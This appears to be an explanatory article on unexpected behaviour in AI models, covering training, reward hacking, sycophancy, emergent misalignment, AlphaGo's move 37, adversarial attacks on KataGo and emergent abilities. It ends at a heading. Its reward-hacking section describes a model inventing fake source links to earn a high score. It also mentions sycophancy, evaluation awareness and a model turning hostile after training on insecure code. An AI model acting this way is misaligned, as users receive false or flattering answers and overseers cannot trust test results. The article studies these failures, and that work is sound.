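# Unexpected behaviour in large AI models: documented cases and their causes

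## How a model is built and released, and what counts as unexpected

Unexpected behaviour is anything an AI model does that its builders neither intended nor predicted. It may be harmful, harmless or useful. A chatbot may turn hostile to its users, an assistant may pick up an odd turn of phrase, and a board-game program may find a strong move that surprises professional players. Builders often learn of such behaviour only after release.

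The developers of a large AI model choose data, a training procedure and a way of scoring results. A computer then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the results score well. The model's behaviour can be unexpected because nobody specifies it line by line. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, contrast this with ordinary software engineering, where programmers write the instructions by hand. They add that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will appear when they train a new model.

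Most of the systems described below are language models, which produce text, or chatbots that companies build on them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A chatbot goes through several stages before the public uses it, and unexpected behaviour can arise at any of them.

### Pretraining

Building a large AI model starts with a very large collection of text. For its 2026 model GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists public material from the internet, data from partner organisations, and text that users, hired trainers and researchers provide or generate. Filters remove some personal information and some harmful content.

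In pretraining, the model receives the opening of a document and predicts what comes next. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly parts of its network influence one another. According to Bengio and colleagues, this continues over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers call the result a base model.

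The builders of a model specify the documents, the design of the network and the task of predicting text, but not how to do the task. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. A model needs some method of multiplication to continue this document correctly, just as it needs the rules of chess to continue the record of a chess game. The model learns such methods during training because they improve its predictions.

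The same goes for people. Marks and colleagues give the example of a short story in which a woman asks an ex-colleague for a reference, unaware that he is after the same job. A good continuation depends on what each of them knows and wants. A base model therefore learns to portray many different characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots from science fiction. Marks and colleagues call these characters personas. In a finished chatbot, the persona is the character the model maintains in its answers, usually a helpful assistant.

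### Post-training

Predicting text well and helping a user are different aims that only partly overlap. A developer can get rough help from a base model by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, so that the most likely continuation is an assistant's reply. Post-training makes that reply more reliable. In the practical handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) divides post-training into three kinds: imitating good examples, training on scores from a model trained to predict people's preferences, and training on scores from a program that checks the answer.

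OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. It first trains a base model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. The builders choose these responses, but not what the model carries over from them to new questions. Marks and colleagues theorise that training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, including traits that the answer never displayed. They are unsure how complete this account is.

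Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores each one, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each source of these scores is called a reward signal. It may be a program that checks a sum or runs code, a second model that has learned from many human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer, or another AI system that acts as judge. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit its written principles, and whether users like them.

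Training combines several signals, and changing their weights can change which answers it favours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one signal rates correctness from 0 to 1, another rates how much users will like the answer, and the total is a weighted sum. A blunt, accurate answer gets 0.9 for correctness and 0.3 for liking. A smoother but less accurate one gets 0.7 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for liking, the accurate answer wins by 0.78 to 0.74. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it loses by 0.66 to 0.78. Training now favours smoothness over accuracy, although no one has written an instruction to do so.

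Reinforcement learning also produces the reasoning in recent models. Before answering or acting, these models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers reward good results, and this training determines much of what the steps look like.

### Reward hacking

Builders use a score to measure whether a model does what they want, but a model can score highly without doing it. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

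Imagine a company that wants its chatbot to support its answers with sources. The automatic grader gives one point to any answer with a web link and nothing to an answer without one, and it never opens the link. In one round of training, the model produces four answers about a small museum's opening hours. One links to the museum's real page, one links to a plausible address that does not exist, and two state that no source is available. The first two earn a point each, so training makes both kinds of answer more likely. A real page exists for only some questions, but the model can invent an address for any question. After thousands of rounds, nearly every answer has a link and the average score is close to perfect, but many of the links are to pages that do not exist.

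The score an answer receives in training can differ from its true value to the builders. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this difference the proxy gap, *r*(*x*, *y*) − *s*(*x*, *y*), where *r* is the true value of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* and *s* is its score. In the museum example, the invented link has *s* = 1 although *r* is low or even negative, while the honest admission has *s* = 0 although *r* is higher. Because the invented link scores higher, training favours the worse answer.

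Wang and colleagues explain that early in training, a higher score usually means a better answer. Heavy optimisation then tends to push the model towards unusual outputs for which the score is a poor guide. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Verma reports a case from small-scale work in which the reward climbed for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell.

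Every type of signal has this problem to some degree. Human raters can favour an authoritative tone or neat formatting, an AI judge has its own blind spots, and a program that checks only the final answer scores a lucky guess the same as sound reasoning. Common results include padding and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest).

Adding more reward signals does not necessarily help. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that each extra component of a reward gives the model something new to exploit. A sparse reward leaves more to the training, which can allow discoveries as well as exploits. The same paper credits AlphaGo's move 37, a celebrated move in the board game Go, to a reward that did not prescribe how to play.

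Strictly speaking, reward hacking happens during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes it from similar behaviour in use, where a model exploits a flaw in a task the user has set. Training may well cause this behaviour, but a shortcut observed in use does not show which reward, if any, taught the model to take it.

### From model to product

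A trained model still needs instructions for its job. The operator, the company running the service, gives these in a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reproduces one that told ChatGPT to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human". The system prompt describes the desired behaviour in words, but how the model responds to them still depends on its training. Operators can change a system prompt without retraining the model, so companies also use it for quick repairs.

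The operator may also connect the model to tools, such as a browser or a command line. A model that acts through tools over many steps is called an agent. The software around it feeds the result of each action back to the model, which then produces the next action. The builders specify the tools and permissions, but the model generates the sequence of actions as it runs. An agent can therefore make mistakes that a text-only chatbot can't, such as wrongly deleting a file or submitting a form.

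Before release, developers run evaluations, which test a model's abilities and conduct. OpenAI described four kinds in 2025. Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff also talk to the model at length, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations look mostly for direct harm by malicious users, and for the most capable models they cover dangers such as biological weapons. Then, in an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version, and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users.

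Testing has grown since then. For GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. The new model received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as its predecessor. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, limits what such results can show.

Some findings from these tests surprise the model's builders. Anthropic lists several behaviours in its model Sonnet 5 that it had not seen in earlier models. One was criticism of a rule in the company's constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The rule requires the model to obey certain absolute limits even when it regards them as unethical. Anthropic discovered this opinion through testing, which suggests that the company had not specified it.

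Companies can release model updates quickly and often. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update to all users over two days. By then it had made five major updates to GPT-4o, the model involved, in under a year. Each one combined many small changes, which the company had often tested separately, into a single new model.

After release, a model receives requests that were not in its training or tests. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Bengio and colleagues mention safeguards that fail when a user writes in a language that is rare in the training data. The model is unchanged from when it was tested, and only the input is different.

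### What counts as unexpected

Three other things resemble unexpected behaviour but should be distinguished from it. The first is deliberate misuse, where a person sets out to cause harm and the model does what that person asks, as when a fraudster gets a chatbot to write a convincing scam email.

Plain errors are more common than unexpected behaviour. Language models sometimes present false statements as fact, which is called hallucination. The builders cannot predict which date or citation a model will get wrong, but they know it will get some wrong, so a single wrong fact does not count as unexpected. A new pattern of errors might count if it had a cause the builders had not foreseen.

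The remaining category is the known flaw that a company accepts at release. A behaviour that was unexpected at first can later become one. In November 2025, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins unusually often, which nobody had planned. The habit was a known flaw by the time a later model, GPT-5.5, showed it in testing, so employees recognised it at once and the company added an instruction to suppress it.

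A behaviour counts as expected only if someone predicted that a particular update would produce it. A general worry is not enough, such as the one OpenAI staff had discussed for some time about sycophancy in GPT-4o before the April 2025 update made the model markedly more sycophantic. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the builders' own accounts of what they foresaw.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

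*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that no one could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. The paper traces the idea to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Researchers disagree about whether such abilities really appear suddenly, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews the debate.

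"Emergent" is also used for behaviour that nobody trained for. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task produces broadly harmful behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code then expressed a desire to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. This definition does not depend on the model's size. An emergent ability is something a model can do, whereas emergent misalignment is a change in what it tends to do, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

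Some of the nine cases occurred in products released to the public. Others come from experiments that researchers designed to provoke or measure a behaviour, or from a company's own tests and internal use. An experiment can show that a model is capable of a behaviour under particular conditions, but Bengio and colleagues caution that such results may not carry over to ordinary use. Each account therefore states where the behaviour occurred.

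## AlphaGo's move 37 and the weakness later found in Go programs

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016 the program played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won four of them. In game two it played a move that looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but it won the game. In game four Lee played a move that seemed just as unlikely, and the program played badly afterwards and lost.

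In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. Go has around 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, so no program can work through them all.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played black in game two. On move 37, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth line. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent's stone towards the edge but usually gives the opponent secure territory there. That exchange is often acceptable against a stone on the third line, but against one on the fourth line the opponent gets a wider strip, which strong players had long thought too much to give away so early.

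One commentator said "I think we're seeing an original move" and double-checked his screens for an error, according to Google Arts & Culture. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, called the move creative and unique. Lee thought for about 15 minutes before replying. He resigned after 211 moves and said afterwards that he had never felt ahead.

Google DeepMind's page about AlphaGo describes move 37 as pivotal. Other experts gave it less weight. The professional An Younggil admired the shoulder hit, but called Lee's answer "exquisite" and thought that control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame. The move was clearly playable, and probably very good, but it did not decide the game by itself.

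### How the program could choose it

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search algorithm. DeepMind first trained one of them, the policy network, on about 30 million moves from games between strong human players. At this stage, the network estimated the probability that a strong human would play each legal move in a given position. Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, which is different from the chance that AlphaGo would play it.

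The program then played a very large number of games against versions of itself, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to make winning play more likely. DeepMind used self-play games to train the value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. The network learns only from who won, so human opinion about the fifth line has no direct influence on its estimate. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that the program must have learned the value of the move in self-play. Bailey also points out that several parts of the training were random, such as the choice of positions from human games. A second training run might therefore have produced a program that played a different move.

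During a game, AlphaGo used both networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the highest-scoring move at every step until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The program estimates the winning chance there and averages the result into the record of every move along the path. A common form of the score is:

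score = average winning chance + prior × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

The prior is the policy network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and *n* is the number that tried this move. The second term is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried. It grows slowly as *N* rises and shrinks as *n* rises.

In an example with invented numbers, move A is conventional, with a prior of 0.4 and an average winning chance of 0.52. Move B is strange, with a prior of 0.0001. The program has not tested B yet, so it starts its winning chance at 0.50. At first, almost every simulation goes to A.

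| State of the search | Score of A | Score of B | Next simulation tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 simulations, B untested | 0.522 | 0.520 | A |
| About 48,000 simulations, B untested | 0.522 | 0.522, just ahead | B |
| B tested once, estimate 0.56 | 0.522 | 0.571 | B |
| B tested 20 times, average 0.55 | 0.522 | 0.551 | B |
| Or: B tested 20 times, average 0.49 | 0.522 | 0.491 | A |

A tiny prior delays a strange move but doesn't rule it out, and the last two rows show alternative outcomes for B. If the opponent has a good answer to B, the simulations find it, B's average drops and the search goes back to A. If B's average holds up against the best replies the search can find, B keeps receiving simulations. After roughly another 48,000, B has more simulations than A, and the program plays B because it chooses the move with the most simulations.

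AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin, which also explains some of its other odd moves. It would choose a move with a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over one with an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Later in game two, its move 167 looked like a blatant error to commentators because it seemed to give Lee a chance. An Younggil suggested that such moves might be better read as a declaration of victory.

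### Move 78

Three days later, in game four, AlphaGo was ahead and commentators had begun to think Lee's position was lost. On move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between black ones near the centre of the board. Gu Li, another top professional, said he had not foreseen it at all. Google gave this move, too, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played.

AlphaGo replied badly. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes posts by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who wrote that the value network's estimate was about 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87". AlphaGo then played a run of very poor moves and resigned at move 180.

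The scoring formula may explain why the search missed the wedge. Move 37 was a candidate in the current position, so every simulation added to its bonus. The bonus for a reply by Lee several moves ahead grows only with the simulations that reach that later position. If 2,500 of them do, a move with a prior of 0.0001 gets a bonus of 0.0001 × √2,500 = 0.005, too little to make up even a small deficit. A contributor to the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* gave much the same explanation at the time, citing an interview with Hassabis.

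This explains only part of the failure. AlphaGo no longer had to foresee the wedge once Lee had played it, yet its estimate stayed too high for another eight moves, so the program was also misjudging the position or missing further replies. Aja Huang of DeepMind said in June 2016 that the team had fixed the weakness and that the program now kept its lead after move 78. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review by a company that sells Go analysis, likewise found that a later program, KataGo, stays comfortably ahead after the wedge. Lee's move apparently does not win against best play, and it worked in this game because AlphaGo could not handle it.

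Experts could not reliably tell an inspired move from a blunder. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, wrote that an early AlphaGo move in game five looked like a mistake "but could have been a creative and effective new move". Redmond suspected that the program, which went on to win the game, had missed a capturing sequence that human players learn to recognise.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

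Later programs learned entirely from self-play and became much stronger than any human. David Wu developed KataGo and released it in 2019. It is the strongest Go program that anyone can download, and many professionals use it to analyse their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for positions that KataGo plays badly.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play thousands of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to KataGo's weights and could not change them. It was rewarded for winning, as in ordinary training, but it had only one opponent to beat.

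The first weakness found was almost a technicality. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. The researchers blocked this with a rule about when KataGo may pass, and they trained a new adversary after the first one lost all 1,000 test games.

The second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. Its moves lead KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. For most of the game, KataGo's value network puts its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. With 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to outplay the best humans, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on good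 consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary otherwise plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it easily. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it learned only to exploit that one opponent's blind spot. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. He then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

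Wang and colleagues had chosen KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. A program that plays against itself should discover its own weaknesses and learn to avoid them. But self-play only exposes mistakes that the program's own style of play can punish, so the program won't learn to defend a ring if it never attacks one.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after further training against the repaired program, the adversary won again with a slightly different ring.

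Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three kinds of repair in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own continuing training on ring positions. For the second, they put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and the program then trained against it. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and is the type KataGo uses. The first two results in this table come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

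| Program under attack | Attack | Program's simulations per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before repair | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same repair | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same repair | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more positions added | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
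| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | "Atari", a ring found by a new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack is unlike the others. KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from recapturing. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained with that rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

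Training against a known attack takes little compute and works well, and more search makes several of the new attacks much weaker. For example, the "atari" adversary's win rate falls from 81% to 4% when KataGo uses 4,096 simulations. But each repaired program lost to some newly trained adversary, usually one trained with a fraction of the compute used to train the program. The rings in these attacks look almost the same to a human, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation, whereas KataGo seems to learn each variety separately.

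The cause is only partly known. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network learns a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. The vision transformer's losses are evidence against this, since it has a different design but the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is the most likely remaining cause, though they have not shown this directly and do not rule out that a much deeper network would avoid the problem. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that combining the two designs substantially reduced an attack's success rate from 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe a hybrid of this kind as more robust but still vulnerable.

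KataGo has continued to train since then, and by the summer of 2026 it could also run on transformer networks. The results above give little reason to expect that change alone to remove the weakness. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, won a match against KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that his win in the second game was the first by any professional against KataGo in an official game.

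Shin does not seem to have used the ring trick. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes a deciding game with little fighting, in which he protected his early lead and took secure territory. Many people in the Go world had expected him to win one game at most. The match gives some idea of how far ahead KataGo is in normal play, since the best human player needed a two-stone start to win, but it does not show whether KataGo's current networks can defend a ring. A much weaker player who knew the trick had beaten an older version after giving it a nine-stone start.

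### Teaching a program's discoveries to grandmasters

If self-play finds good moves that people have overlooked, people may be able to learn from them. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this in chess with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games.

Researchers looked for patterns in the activity of AlphaZero's network that distinguish the lines of play its search prefers from those it rejects. They kept a pattern, which they called a concept, only if they could teach it to another version of the program through examples and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions illustrating the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero chose, and attempted new positions of the same kind.

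All four players improved, but that is a very small sample, and practice with unusual puzzles could account for some of the gain. Still, the result supports the view that at least some of what AlphaZero discovered is new to humans and that they can learn it.

### Whether "unexpected" is the right word

Move 37 helped AlphaGo win, as DeepMind wanted, but the program's builders had not planned that particular move and could not have predicted it. One of AlphaGo's creators said that the team made the data sets and the training algorithms but had no idea which moves would result. Google wrote that the 4–1 score surprised everyone, including Google.

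Move 37 was unexpected because it contradicted a firm belief experts held about such moves. Being hard to predict is not enough to make a move unexpected, since almost any single move by a strong program is hard to predict. The program pursued its intended goal by unexpected means. This differs from optimisation towards a faulty score, which is how OpenAI explained its models' habit of mentioning goblins.

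KataGo, like AlphaGo, was correctly rewarded for winning, but this did not protect it from the ring attack. Its self-play games left out a kind of position that a hostile opponent could easily create, which makes the attack a case of distribution shift. The adversary found the attack much as AlphaGo found its shoulder hit, by searching for whatever wins and ignoring how people normally play. What was a defect for KataGo's developers was therefore a successful discovery for the researchers who trained the adversary.

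In Go, at least, anyone can check a strange move against the undisputed result of the game. The program's own confidence is a less reliable check. AlphaGo estimated that it was ahead from the middle of game two, which it won, but it still put its chance of winning at about 70% when it made the mistake that lost it game four.

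## Abilities that appeared as language models grew

Language models learn to predict text, and they develop skills such as arithmetic and translation along the way. Developers can forecast quite well how accurate a larger model's predictions will be on average, but they have often failed to foresee its skills. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to forecasting the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. Any one skill affects only a tiny part of the text a model predicts, so that skill can change abruptly while the average improves smoothly.

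Most of the evidence comes from models that are now obsolete, and the sizes at which they acquired particular skills are only of historical interest. Developers of new models still have difficulty predicting which skills will appear as their models grow.

### Scaling laws

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if *p* was 1 and 0.69 if *p* was 0.5. The average loss over a large body of text measures how badly the model predicts.

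Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, which is another word for weights. Given enough data and training, the loss closely followed this formula:

*L*(*N*) = (*N*<sub>c</sub> / *N*)<sup>0.076</sup>

*N* is the number of parameters, and *N*<sub>c</sub> is a constant that depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2<sup>−0.076</sup>, or about 0.95. A tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. Researchers call a formula like this a scaling law, and Kaplan and colleagues found similar ones for the amounts of data and computation.

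Researchers now mostly use a version that covers parameters and data together, which *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives as:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *e* + *a*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *b*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*D* is the number of tokens in the training data, and *e* is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became. Researchers fit the other constants to measurements.

The 2020 version of the scaling laws implied that developers should increase parameters much faster than data. Later work found that the two should grow at the same rate, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) say in *Small-Scale Experiments* that early language models were under-trained as a result. Still, scaling laws let developers estimate what a given improvement in loss would cost, which Ganguli and colleagues think made large models a safer investment. But developers can't tell from a predicted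 5% fall in loss whether a model will be able to add numbers.

### GPT-3 and the first jumps

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its kind. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested whether it could pick up a task from examples in the prompt in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). A tester might write several English phrases with their French translations, then one more English phrase, and the model would continue with a translation. This process, called in-context learning, leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its effect lasts only as long as the examples remain in the prompt.

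"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, tested the idea that larger models might be much better at learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. On average over 42 benchmarks they were, but individual skills improved far less evenly. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 80%. None had any specific training in arithmetic.

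The full-size GPT-3 was apparently calculating sums rather than recalling them from its training data. Brown and colleagues searched that data for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found only 17, and the model's wrong answers often looked as if it had failed to carry a digit. Scores on several word puzzles rose more smoothly with model size than arithmetic scores did, but no model of any size could restore a word spelled backwards.

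Wei and colleagues collected dozens of jumps like the one in addition and called them emergent abilities. One was on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Developers can easily misjudge why scores stay flat as models grow. Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is another example. GPT-3 scored at chance, and Brown and colleagues suggested that its design might be the reason. They proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google later got scores above chance without that change, by enlarging PaLM from 62 billion parameters to 540 billion.

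Abilities depended on more than size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance and the much larger GPT-3 did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. The way testers phrase a task also matters. Prompting models to write out intermediate steps improved their answers to maths problems, but only once the models reached around 100 billion parameters.

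### The scoring objection

A language model's score can jump without a sudden change in its abilities. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that researchers created many of these jumps by marking answers as either completely right or completely wrong.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the tokens are independent, the whole answer is right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>.

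| Probability that each token is right | Probability that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

As *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.99, the language model goes from usually failing to usually succeeding, although it averaged only two mistakes per answer at 0.80. Small tests exaggerate the effect. At *p* = 0.50, about one answer in 1,000 is right, so the model will probably score zero on a 200-question test. This calculation assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real tokens, but it reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

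"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) argues that apparent jumps in ability as models grow can result from how answers are scored. The researchers tested GPT-3 and related models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the jumps claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One required an exact match, and the other gave a point only if the model's top choice was correct. They then produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

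Testing too few models can also make a smooth curve look like a jump. With only five models spread over a huge range of sizes, a steep S-shaped curve is hard to tell from a sudden break. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) compares many more models and finds smooth curves on tasks from Wei and colleagues' list. Its method often predicted where scores would start to rise sharply, using only models that did slightly better than chance.

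Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, a research institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He and his co-authors are more cautious in the paper, where they allow that language models may have other abilities that really are emergent.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models assigned steadily higher probability to the right answers as they grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But this did not let the researchers predict when the scores would rise. The jump also still matters under smoother scoring, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless to most people who need the total. The objection is strongest as practical advice, because a developer who measures *p* in small models may be able to anticipate the jump.

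Other researchers accept the scores but dispute what they mean. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Lu and colleagues attribute the supposed new abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. On this view, larger models get better at using examples in a prompt, and the separate "abilities" are applications of that one skill.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

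The best test of the scoring objection is to replace the strict score and see whether the jump disappears. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and maths word problems in English and Chinese, all three models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Models with equal losses performed about equally well, regardless of size.

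The threshold remained when Du and colleagues used smoother scores on the exam questions. One was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. Schaeffer and colleagues had argued the opposite because the jumps in LaMDA, another Google model, disappeared when they used the same score.

The disagreement is about what counts as improvement. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random with complete confidence gets an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while one that gives each option a probability of 25% gets 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score just by becoming less confident, without getting any better at identifying the right answer. Du and colleagues' models improved before the threshold, but their scores were still no better than 0.75. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement could also have come from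 lower confidence.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens. Du and colleagues also warn that larger models will not necessarily have further thresholds.

Chance is another explanation for some jumps. Training starts from random weights, and most studies train only one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of tiny models on addition from different random weights, then tested them on longer numbers than the training data contained. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, so a researcher who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump where the odds of success had risen only slightly.

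Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters. They randomly reset its last layers 80 times and retrained each copy on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, almost every copy scored near zero. With 10%, some copies learned to give valid multiple-choice answers and others did not. With more than 20%, all of them learned. Every copy of a version three times as large learned with only 10%. The two groups were still visible with a smooth score, so strict marking cannot be the whole explanation. However, the split mainly reflected whether a copy had learned the answer format, which is a modest skill.

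The most direct evidence for real jumps comes from inside the models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of small language models saved at many points in training. They used five model sizes, each trained from ten random starts. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved copies. The timing varied from run to run, and some of the smaller models never learned the task.

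At the same moment, there was a change in several attention heads, the parts of the network that control which earlier tokens it uses at each step. One head that had spread its attention almost evenly now focused on the previous token, and another focused on the token to be copied. The researchers then transferred the attention patterns of 16 heads from the model saved just after the jump to the one saved just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, although the rest of the earlier model was unchanged. The new patterns were therefore a cause of the skill, and strict scoring cannot explain the result. But the tasks were simple, and the largest model had only 410 million parameters, while GPT-3 had over 400 times as many.

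### Predicting a new ability

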